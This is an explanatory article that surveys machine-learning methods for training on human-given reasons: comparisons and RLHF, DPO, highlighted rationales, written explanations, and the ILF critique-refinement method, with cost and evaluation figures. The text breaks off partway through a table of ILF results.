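# Learning from human-given reasons: rationales, critiques and natural-language feedback

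## What a comparison leaves out and what a stated reason could add

Learning from human-given reasons is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge a system's outputs and give reasons for their judgments, and the system learns from both. The reason may be a highlighted phrase, a paragraph of criticism, a sentence defending a choice, or a rule with its justification. Most training on human judgment instead uses comparisons, in which a person judging outputs (a rater) reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one without saying why. Training language models on comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

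Comparisons became the standard because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. The data are still expensive, and even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars. Asking raters for their reasons as well adds to that cost, so the reasons have to provide something that more comparisons would not.

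### How comparisons train a model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the best-known version of this method, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. About 40 hired contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst, which gave a batch of comparisons for each prompt. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of an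 InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The step from verdicts to scores needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

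Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Training uses only which response in each pair the rater preferred. Some interfaces let raters say that A is much better or slightly better than B, but Lambert notes that in early work with an eight-point scale of this kind, the developers reduced the answers to a yes or no before training.

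A shorter route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage: a high score, minus a penalty (of strength β) for drifting away from the starting model. For any scoring function r, the language model π that best meets this goal has a known form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Solving that expression for r gives

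$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

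with y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. This is DPO. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the push is larger where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Either way, a training example consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser. If the rater had a reason, it has no place in the formula.

### An example with two features

Suppose raters compare summaries of news reports, and each summary's score is a weighted sum of its accuracy and length. In every training pair, the preferred summary happens to be one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. Suppose we then apply three candidate sets of weights to a new pair in which the more accurate summary is one unit shorter.

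| Weights (accuracy, length) | Probability of the choice raters made, training pairs | Probability that the more accurate summary wins, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic is short. In training, the winner's lead is the accuracy weight plus the length weight, which is 2 in all three rows, and σ(2) = 0.88. On the new pair the lead is the accuracy weight minus the length weight: 2, −2 and 0. (Larger weights would fit these unanimous raters even better. A total of 2 keeps the numbers readable.)

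More pairs of the same kind would not help, because the training loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. The usual training procedure does not favor accuracy either. If both weights start at zero, every pair raises both by the same amount, so they end at (1, 1) and the model gives both options in the new pair the same score.

Rafailov and colleagues discuss a similar-looking but harmless ambiguity in Bradley-Terry. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which language model is best. The ambiguity between accuracy and length does matter, because the three weightings favor different summaries once accuracy and length no longer go together. Length here is what the literature calls a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies the preferred outputs in training but is not why people preferred them.

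Suppose the raters add "because it is accurate." If they mean this as the whole reason, the length weight is zero, and since the weights total 2, the only candidate left is (2, 0). This gives the accurate summary in the new pair a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If they mean it as one reason among possible others, it rules out (0, 2) but still allows (1, 1) and everything between (1, 1) and (2, 0). A system that uses the stated reason therefore also has to determine whether the raters meant it to be complete.

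Better-chosen comparisons can also distinguish the three weightings. If raters see enough pairs of summaries of equal length, one of them a unit more accurate, the weightings predict that they will choose the more accurate one with probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73. Where a developer already suspects that length is affecting the ratings, this may well be the easier fix. But real answers differ in tone, layout, confidence, vocabulary and much else at once, and a developer has to suspect a feature before testing it, with a separate set of pairs for each one. A rater who gives a reason can name the feature that mattered before anyone has thought to vary it.

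People tend to prefer longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association of the twelve text features they measured. The participants had already filled in a survey about what they wanted from an AI, but it did not mention length. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers people prefer are systematically longer than the ones they reject, even when the preferred answers are no better on safety-related criteria.

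In the same study by Chen and colleagues, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. A rater could therefore write "because it is accurate" in good faith about a summary that looked accurate partly because it was long. Psychologists also have evidence that people sometimes misreport the causes of their choices. What participants wrote was still informative, at least about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, whereas their general priorities (factuality, safety, creativity and so on) did not predict that weight.

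### Reasons as explanations of choice

Theorists of rational choice have worked out a general account of cases like this example. The classical theory explains a choice by a preference. For example, someone took the teaching job over the banking job because she preferred it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, find this unilluminating and of little use for prediction, since a ranking of old options doesn't cover new ones. In their theory, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties and cares about only some of those properties. They explain her choices with a "reasons structure", which consists of a function that picks out the properties she cares about in each context and a ranking of bundles of those properties. She chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest.

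Their running example is fruit at a dinner party. Bonnie always takes the largest piece. Pauline also likes large pieces, but she cares more about being polite, so she avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. When offered two small apples and two big bananas, both women take a banana. An observer who saw only baskets like this could not tell the two women apart. If the basket has only one banana, Bonnie takes it and Pauline takes an apple.

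Because properties can recombine, a reasons structure can apply to options that nobody has yet offered. But several structures may fit the same observed choices and predict different next ones, as (2, 0) and (0, 2) do. Dietrich and List suggest several ways to decide between them, including simplicity and evidence from outside the choices, such as what people say. They also conjecture that people may have better access to the properties they are weighing than to the background conditions that made those properties matter. Another of their guests, William, forgets his manners whenever he smells chocolate. On this view, he could probably report that he wanted the biggest fruit, but might not know that the smell had influenced his choice.

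In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Schwarz considers a case where you choose coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, and the café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. The color of the cup predicts your choice perfectly but is not your reason for it. Schwarz sees no informative way for the theory to rule out "red cup" as the property you cared about, and proposes that the theory take the notion of a reason as basic rather than try to define it. For machine learning, the example illustrates the problem with comparisons more than it refutes the theory. A formula fitted to these choices cannot by itself distinguish a preference for the taste from a preference for the cup. Distinguishing them requires asking the drinker for a reason or observing what they choose when the coffee comes in a blue cup.

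### The forms a reason can take

Reasons reach a training process in several shapes, and the shape decides how much of the rater's thinking a system can recover.

| Form | What the person supplies | In the case of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence | A highlight on the words that support a verdict | The rater underlines a correct date |
| Critique | A written account of what is wrong or right with one output, often with advice | "The vote was on Tuesday, so change the date" |
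| Explanation of a choice | A statement of why one output beats another | "A is better because it is accurate" |
| Named criterion | The standard behind the verdict, often from a fixed list | "Accuracy" |
| Explained rule | A general instruction with its grounds | "Put accuracy before completeness, because readers act on what they read" |

In this field, a rationale is any stated or marked justification for a label or a comparison, so the term covers both an underlined date and an explanation of a choice. A highlight shows where the rater looked but not what she thought. She may have underlined the date because it was correct, prominent or precise. A critique doesn't need a second answer for comparison, and a developer can use it to produce an improved version of the output. An explained rule is written before any particular case and has to apply to cases its author never saw.

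Named criteria are the easiest to count and check, but someone must draw up the list. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that a list fixed in advance suits tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but fails in open-ended conversation, where the relevant standard changes from one exchange to the next.

Schwarz also distinguishes reasons that name something a person wants from reasons that matter only because of something else the person wants. This distinction is independent of the categories in the table. Rain, for example, is a reason to carry an umbrella only because you want to stay dry. Raters give both kinds of reason. When they say "It is accurate", accuracy is something they want, but when they say "It cites the minutes of the meeting", the citation is a sign of what they want. A system that learned to value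 citations for their own sake would have replaced the old spurious feature with a new one.

### Three questions to put to each method

Collecting reasons does not guarantee that a system learns from them as reasons. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), developers often reduce critiques and other rich feedback to a score or a pairwise preference before training, which loses some of the content. Three questions help identify what content remains.

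1. Prediction: does the reason improve the prediction of people's choices?
2. Separation: does the reason change the system's behavior in a separation test, that is, on new cases in which the stated reason and a spurious feature point in opposite directions?
3. Defeat: can the system let a reason lose its force when another fact outweighs or cancels it, or when the person takes it back?

Researchers most often report how well a system predicts preferences, because they can test this on any set of held-out comparisons. Success shows only that the reasons made the preference signal more informative. In the example, all three weightings score 0.88 on held-out pairs that resemble the training pairs, so researchers can't tell from a high score which weighting a system has learned.

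A real gain in accuracy can also come from something other than the content of the reason. In the survey's analysis of HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons with written comments, a rater's bare verdict already carried most of the information about which answer the majority would choose, and the comments added only a little. But the comments were quite informative about how strongly the rater felt. A system that used them to tell confident verdicts from near ties could give less weight to the noisy pairs and predict choices better while remaining at (1, 1).

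Wang and colleagues studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before naming the better one, and compared those critiques with human ones. In 20 to 30 percent of the cases where such a model picked the right answer, its critique was flawed. For one small model the figure was 44 percent. In one of their illustrations, on the causes of the French Revolution, the model and the human rater both prefer answer A. The model calls both answers factually correct and praises A's structure, while the rater preferred A because B got the history wrong. With only two possible verdicts, a model will often be right by luck or because it relies on a correlated feature. Learning the right reason may also fail to improve the verdicts. A system that had moved from (1, 1) to (2, 0) because of a stated reason would show no gain on ordinary held-out pairs.

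A separation test, such as the blue cup or the basket with one banana left, checks the system's predictions where the rival explanations disagree, so it can show that the reason changed what the system responds to. A fair test also needs an otherwise identical system trained on the same comparisons without the reasons. Otherwise a good result might come entirely from what the model had already learned, and language models have already learned a good deal about what people value in a summary.

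Even a reason that cleanly passes that test can be defeated by other reasons. The model in Dietrich and List (2013), *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, shows what this would involve. It distinguishes the reasons that currently move a person from a standing "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of reasons. Suppose someone comparing health-care systems could be moved by two reasons, that care is available to everyone and that it is cheap for her, and she ranks availability alone above cheapness alone. While only cheapness moves her, she prefers a cheap, restricted system to an expensive, universal one. Once availability moves her as well, her preference reverses. Cheapness still counts in favor of the restricted system, but availability outweighs it. If availability later stops moving her, her preference flips back, though her ranking of the combinations has stayed the same throughout.

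An accurate summary that names a confidential source is still accurate, but an editor should reject it. If someone asks for a parody of the article, accuracy is no longer a merit. A model that simply adds up weighted features, with a fixed weight of 2 on accuracy, can handle the confidential source if its weight on privacy is large enough, but it can't handle the parody, because accuracy raises the score whatever the task. Actual reward models are large neural networks and could learn such exceptions from comparisons that show them. Withdrawing a reason is harder. A rater who learns that her source was wrong, and that a summary she called accurate was not, would want to remove that reason and whatever followed from it. A network trained on comparisons doesn't store the reason separately, so the developer has to correct the data and train again.

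## Highlighted evidence: training text classifiers on raters' rationales

Researchers encountered the limits of verdicts without reasons well before anyone trained chatbots on comparisons. In the 2000s, a common task was text classification, in which a program learns from labeled examples to sort documents into categories, such as favorable and unfavorable film reviews. The program learns from a label that a review is favorable, but not which of its several hundred words make it so. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) suggested that raters highlight those words as they read.

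They used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them favorable. In 1,800 of these, which already had the correct labels, one of the authors highlighted phrases that supported the label, averaging between eight and nine per review. In a favorable review, these phrases gave reasons to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting." Under the guidelines, raters didn't have to mark everything and could skim the plot summary.

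### Learning from deleted phrases

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a standard method of the time. In essence, it gave each of the 17,744 words in its vocabulary a weight, added up the weights of the words that occurred in a review, and classified the review as favorable if the total was high enough.

To use the highlights, the researchers made several copies of each training review and deleted one highlighted phrase from each copy. The classifier should be less sure about a copy than about the original, because the copy lacks evidence that the rater found important. Write w for the weights, x for the review, v for a copy, and y for the correct label (+1 or −1). Ordinary training asks for y(w·x) ≥ 1, which means the right verdict with something to spare. Zaidan and colleagues added a second condition for every copy:

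$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu.$$

Deleting a highlighted phrase must now lower the classifier's confidence by at least μ. The researchers chose μ by testing values on held-out reviews. Training can violate any of these conditions in exchange for a penalty, which limits the damage from a careless highlight.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, removing about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the training reviews raised accuracy to 91.7 percent. The unmarked text also mattered, since a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did even worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out.

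The same condition would help with the accurate and long summaries of the previous section. Suppose a rater marks the passage that makes a summary accurate, and deleting it removes one unit of accuracy while barely changing the length. The condition then requires the accuracy weight to be at least μ. If μ is 1.5 and the two weights still total 2, a model that would have ended at (1, 1) ends at (1.5, 0.5), and the accurate summary's chance of winning the new pair rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The length weight shrinks but doesn't have to reach zero. The method therefore treats a highlight as one reason among possible others, which is appropriate when the guidelines allow raters to leave reasons out.

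The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the result shows better prediction but not separation. The classifier also couldn't recognize when a reason was defeated, because its only input was which words occurred in a review. The word "enchanting" counted in a film's favor even if the review said the romance was "anything but enchanting".

In the same paper, the researchers sketched a second method that treats highlights as testimony about the rater's own weights. It looks for the weights θ that make both the labels y and the highlights r as probable as possible:

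$$\prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p_{\theta'}(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta).$$

The second factor is the probability that a rater with those weights would highlight what this rater did. It can account for a rater's limited patience, sloppiness and habit of marking some kinds of evidence more than others. It also works where deleting the highlighted evidence makes no sense. For example, if someone circles the crossing lines that distinguish an 8 from a 0, there is no obvious way to erase the crossing without drawing something new. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later built such a model in *Modeling Annotators*.

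### Explanations in sentences, and how they leak

Written explanations can say more than highlights. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added them to a natural language inference dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In this task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), a later paper that used the explanations, crowd workers first highlighted the words that could explain the correct label and then wrote an explanation using them. Given "A woman is asleep on a train" and "A woman is reading," for instance, a worker might highlight "asleep" and "reading" and write that nobody can read while asleep. Camburu and colleagues trained models on these explanations and had the models produce their own.

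Written explanations are harder to check than highlights. People word the same explanation in so many ways that automatic scoring is unreliable, according to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), and researchers usually sample 50 to 100 human explanations and compare them with the system's by hand.

People can also write explanations that add no information. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses "explanation" for whatever one would collect by asking a person why a data point has its label. Some answers to that question only repeat the data point, and *NILE* dropped every training example whose explanation contained one of its two input sentences in full. Others repeat the label, which researchers call label leakage. In a preference dataset, "A is better because it is the better answer" would leak the label.

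Leakage matters because it raises a rationale's score on the usual measures. A common way to score a rationale is to take the difference in accuracy between a model that is given it and one that isn't. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried this on a set of yes-or-no questions. One question, whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, came with the human-written rationale that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Across the dataset, rationales like this scored 0.138 on one established measure, while the sentence "The answer is True" (or False) scored 0.406.

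Their own measure uses a small model to find the words in a rationale that reveal the label. It then rewrites those words to suit each possible label and trains an evaluator to ignore the differences between versions. On this measure, the human rationales scored 0.115 and the bare answer 0.038. Adding the bare answer to the human rationale barely changed the score (0.119).

A leaked label adds nothing in training, because the learner already has the label. An explanation can help only if it contains information that the text and label don't convey and that applies to other cases. "People can ride horses" applies to other cases. But a study that measures usefulness only by predictive accuracy with the rationale in view could easily rank an explanation that merely leaks the label above it.

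### Penalizing reliance on unmarked words

Highlights, meanwhile, found a new use with neural networks. These have no single weight for each word, so researchers compute an importance score instead, for example from how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's numerical representation. Explanation regularization trains the network to give the right label and, at the same time, to have importance scores that match a person's highlights. The loss is

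$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Phi(\hat r, r),$$

where r̂ is the list of importance scores, r is 1 for each highlighted word and 0 for each of the others, Φ measures the mismatch, and λ sets how much it counts. In the simplest version, Φ is the average absolute difference between the two lists.

The zeros make this a stronger constraint than Zaidan and colleagues'. The method penalizes the network for relying on unmarked words, so it treats the highlights as the whole reason. In the summaries example, it pushes toward (2, 0). The developer wants this if the rater marked everything that mattered, but if the rater skimmed, the network also learns to ignore good evidence.

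In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest of the tests described here. They trained a small language model, BigBird-Base, on short film reviews and tested it on similar reviews, other kinds of reviews, and contrast sets. A contrast set consists of real examples that people have edited by hand to change the right answer. A model passes only if it gets both the original and the edited versions right.

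| Test | No highlights | Human highlights | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, as in training | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Contrast set: original and edits all right | 73.9 | 81.5 | 83.5 |

*Percentages from Joshi and colleagues, averaged over three training runs, for one way of computing importance scores.*

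On reviews like those in training, the highlights made no difference. The contrast set is close to a separation test because its edits reverse a review's meaning but leave much of the other text unchanged, so a model that relies on incidental features will tend to repeat its old answer. The comparison model had the same labels and lacked only the highlights, so the contrast-set result is fairly good evidence that the highlights changed what the model responded to.

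For the last column, the researchers replaced the human highlights with an automatic rule that marked every word found in two published dictionaries of positive and negative terms, and the model did about as well. It therefore seems to have learned to look at emotionally loaded words in general, not a rater's reason for any particular verdict, which makes the result a weaker example of learning from someone's reasons. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported an early sign of this, finding machine-generated highlights as helpful as human ones. Current language models learn to look at such words from ordinary text, so the accuracy gains in this section are mainly of historical interest.

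Natural language inference is harder to sum up in a simple rule, because the answer depends on how words in the two sentences relate. Training on highlights from e-SNLI raised the model's score on a second inference dataset from 46 to as much as 55. On the contrast set, however, with the same way of computing importance, the share of examples it got right in every version was 15 to 17 percent, compared with 17 percent without highlights. Highlights may have helped so little because marking "asleep" and "reading" doesn't show that the two exclude each other.

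Joshi and colleagues also tested something close to defeat, using artificial sentences in which an edit reverses the meaning. With training on highlights, the failure rate fell from 60 to 37 percent when the edit turned a negative sentence positive, but rose from 32 to 35 percent when it turned a positive sentence negative amid distracting text. Neither change is reliable, because the rates had standard deviations of roughly 10 to 17 points across training runs.

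Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag any post that contains words such as "Muslim" or "gay," a known spurious feature. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues marked those words as unimportant and all others as important. They measured bias by how far the false-alarm rate for posts with each group word differed from the overall rate. Of the five mismatch measures they tried, four made this bias worse on all three datasets, and the fifth roughly halved it. The four require every ordinary word in the post to count as important, which is false, while the fifth requires only that the ordinary words rank above the group words. A correct reason ("the group word is not what makes this hateful") therefore increased or reduced the bias depending on how the loss function expressed it.

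### What the reasons cost

Three studies timed raters with and without rationales.

| Study | Task | Label alone | Label and rationale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | Film reviews, per kilobyte of text, four raters | 7 to 25 seconds | 17 to 61 seconds | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| McDonnell and colleagues | Relevance of a web page to a search, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds | 1.1 |
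| Joshi and colleagues | Short film reviews | 141 seconds | 263 seconds | 1.9 |

Three of Zaidan's four raters took very roughly twice as long to label a review when they also highlighted their reasons, and the fourth took four and a half times as long. All four were faster doing both tasks at once than separately. Raters have to find some reasons anyway when they label a review, and highlighting only makes those reasons explicit.

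If highlighting doubles the time spent on each review, an annotator could label twice as many reviews without highlights in about the same time. In Zaidan's experiment, 800 reviews with highlights gave 89.3 percent accuracy, while 1,600 without gave 88.5, so highlighting was a slightly better use of the time. For the slowest highlighter, labeling more reviews without highlights would have been better.

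Joshi and colleagues compared labels alone with labels plus highlights for the same amount of rater time. They started with 1,000 labeled sentences and considered what up to 48 more hours of rating could add. Based on measured rating times, raters could use the full 48 hours to label 1,229 more sentences, or to label and highlight 657. The researchers sampled training sets of those sizes and tested the resulting classifiers. On the contrast set, the extra labels raised the score from 71.8 to 77.1 percent, and the smaller set with highlights raised it to 78.7 percent. A highlighted sentence therefore helped about as much as two sentences with labels alone.

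Their bolder claim is that half an hour of highlighting did about as much as 24 hours of labeling on new kinds of reviews. Highlighting sentences that already have labels is quicker, at 110 seconds each, so half an hour covers about 16 sentences, which would do as much as 615 labels. The contrast-set scores suggest that the two look equal there because neither had a measurable effect. Half an hour of highlights gave 72.2 percent, 24 hours of labels gave 71.6, and no extra work gave 71.8. Scores for the starting model alone had a standard deviation of nearly 7 points across training runs.

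The pay in this study shows how easily a planner can underestimate how long annotation takes. The researchers set the rates from rough guesses about time, paying $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for highlights on a labeled sentence, and $0.35 for both. They then found that adding highlights to a label took about two more minutes on average, for which workers earned ten cents. They report paying at least $16 an hour, but at the average times they measured, the rates come to about $6.40 an hour for labels, $9.80 for highlights, and $4.80 for both.

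Asking for reasons can also change the labels. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. A second version of the task paid the same five cents but also required workers to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their verdict. With this requirement, agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the share of individual verdicts that matched expert judgments rose from 65 to 80 percent. The researchers got these gains without using the pasted sentences. Having to justify a verdict probably discouraged careless clicking.

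The excerpts also helped improve the verdicts. When a second worker saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt, they corrected 82 percent of the errors and introduced no new ones. Dropping verdicts whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts improved the pooled verdicts too. Having workers argue helps further on hard questions. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who disagreed and let them debate, which raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on one task.

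McDonnell's study found that rationales added almost no time, but the 29-second figure covers only workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. These workers made up only 8 percent of the workforce but supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took longer, and their times fell more slowly when they had to find an excerpt.

Joshi and colleagues did not see the same improvement in labels. Agreement was 0.74 when raters only labeled and 0.70 when they also highlighted. But they had screened their raters with a qualifying task and thrown out low-effort responses, so there was less carelessness for highlighting to prevent. The overlap between raters' highlights also fell, from 0.78 when raters were given the correct label to 0.66 when they had to choose it. Part of that drop is to be expected, since raters who disagree about the label will look for different evidence.

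### The same label for different reasons

Raters who agree on the label also differ in what they mark. Zaidan's four raters had averages ranging from 5 to 11 highlighted phrases per review. The most thorough rater marked at least part of 80 percent of the phrases that the most sparing rater chose, while the most sparing rater marked at least part of only 40 percent of the most thorough rater's phrases. Much of the difference was therefore due to diligence, but not all of it. One rater highlighted a passage that began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call the review favorable, and another highlighted part of the same passage as a reason to call it unfavorable.

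Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, looked for systematic differences between groups. They recruited 744 raters in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Each rater labeled about ten items from one of three datasets, two of review sentences and one of common-sense questions, and marked the words that supported the label. The researchers compared the marks only on the 522 of 1,243 items that all six groups had labeled the same way.

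Even there, the marks differed. White raters' marks were on average closest to everyone else's. On the review sentences, young Black raters' marks overlapped least with those of the other groups. Overall, marks overlapped least on the common-sense questions. For example, raters might all pick "bus depot" when asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, but one might mark "people standing" as the reason and another "a line outside."

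Each group had one rater per item, so a mismatch on a single item might reflect a difference between two individuals rather than between their groups. Only the averages over many items give evidence about group differences, and those averages cover only the 42 percent of items on which everyone agreed.

Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the human marks with the words that most influenced the predictions of 16 language models. Overlap was low, averaging 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models generally matched older and white raters best. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged about 0.05. Larger models tended to predict the labels better but, in most comparisons, matched the human marks less well. A model that agreed with a group's labels did not necessarily rely on the words the group had marked.

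If a developer applies explanation regularization using one group's highlights, every word that only another group marked gets a target of zero, and the model learns to ignore evidence that led other people to the same correct answer. This is less of a problem with the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues, which train the model to rely on the marked words without requiring it to ignore the others.

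## Written critiques used to rewrite answers: Imitation learning from Language Feedback

A written critique can point out that a summary leaves out the main event and explain what it should say instead, while a highlight can only mark words already in the text. A language model that can follow the critique can use it to rewrite the summary. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method based on this idea and tried it with 100 critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 critiques and named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF).

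### From critique to training example

The 2023 version has five steps.

1. A language model writes a draft, such as a summary of a post.
2. A rater reads the post and the draft and writes a critique.
3. A language model receives the post, the draft and the critique, and writes five refinements.
4. A language model scores each refinement. The prompt asks whether the new text incorporates the critique, and the score is the probability of "Yes" as against "No", averaged over five wordings of the question. The refinement with the highest score wins.
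5. The developers fine-tune a model (train it further) to produce the winning refinement from the post alone.

They can then collect critiques of the new model's drafts and repeat the process. A language model rewrites the drafts here, whereas people do this in part of HelpSteer3.

Suppose a draft summary says a vote was on Monday, and the rater writes, "The vote was on Tuesday, so change the date." The refinement gives the right day, and the training example pairs the article with the corrected summary. The example leaves out the draft and the critique, so the model isn't trained on the reason for the change. It may learn to report dates more accurately, but only from the corrected summaries, as it would from any other good summaries. If the rater later withdraws the critique, the developers have to remove the example and retrain the model, as with comparisons.

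The method also needs a model that can follow a critique, and not all models could at the time. Scheurer and colleagues generated sentences containing up to ten insults and asked models to remove up to three specific insults. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5 percent of the time. The rate was 8.2 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter version and about 1 percent for the smallest, so the researchers used only the largest models from then on.

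### Why the authors call it Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from prior probabilities and revises them in light of evidence. In ILF, the prior is the model's current probability π(y | x) of giving answer y to prompt x. The evidence is that the answer is good by human standards. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y).$$

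The update raises the probability of answers that were already likely under the model and that people would call good, and lowers the probability of the rest. Scheurer and colleagues make the second factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the score from step 4. The best policy in ordinary RLHF has the same form, so one can read RLHF as the same kind of update with a reward model as the source of evidence.

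Computing this product for every possible summary is infeasible, so ILF uses the draft, critique and refinement to find samples that are likely to score well. It alternates between using critiques to get better answers than the model would write unaided and training the model to write those answers. Statisticians call this pattern expectation-maximization. As shortcuts, ILF treats all refinements as equally likely to be generated and keeps only the best one.

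The derivation assumes without proof that the critiques are informative and that refinements improve on drafts, so experiments are needed to find out whether the critiques help at all. It also uses each critique only to find a better answer to one prompt, not as evidence about what people value in summaries generally.

### What 5,000 critiques bought

Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 experienced raters through a data-labeling company. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, a rater compared two machine-written summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost about $40,000.

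On a smaller set of posts, raters took an average of 62 seconds to make a comparison, 183 seconds to write a critique, and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. A critique therefore took about as long as three comparisons, and almost as long as writing the summary itself.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements and had raters rank its summaries of 698 new posts against human-written ones. The ILF model's summaries beat the human summaries 31.3 percent of the time. GPT-3 reached 28.9 percent when trained on the raters' ideal summaries and 27.3 percent when trained on the uncorrected drafts. The model that wrote those drafts reached 22.5 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over training on human summaries could easily be chance. In a second evaluation, ILF scored 36.0 percent and training on human summaries scored 35.4 percent.

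A tie is a respectable result for ILF, because the human summaries used for training beat the drafts 83 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the chosen refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 learned more easily from the refinements because they were closer to what it already tended to write.

Plain comparisons did better than ILF. The researchers trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the drafting model. In the second evaluation, these summaries won 45.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for ILF, and the method used a third of the rater time. Producing them takes more computation, since the system writes 64 summaries for every one it delivers.

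Picking the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model raised the win rate to 50.8 percent, level with the human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that critiques and comparisons teach a model different things. They may be right, but they did not report using the same selection with GPT-3 trained on drafts or on human summaries, and either model might have gained as much.

### How much the critique itself contributed

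The most useful evidence comes from the refinements the model wrote before any fine-tuning. The researchers also asked the model to improve its drafts without the critiques.

| Summary | Preferred to the draft | Fixes the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Refined without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refined with the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refined with the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
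| Written from scratch by a rater | 83.2% | 74.0% |

*Percentages from Scheurer and colleagues, with standard errors of about 2 points.*

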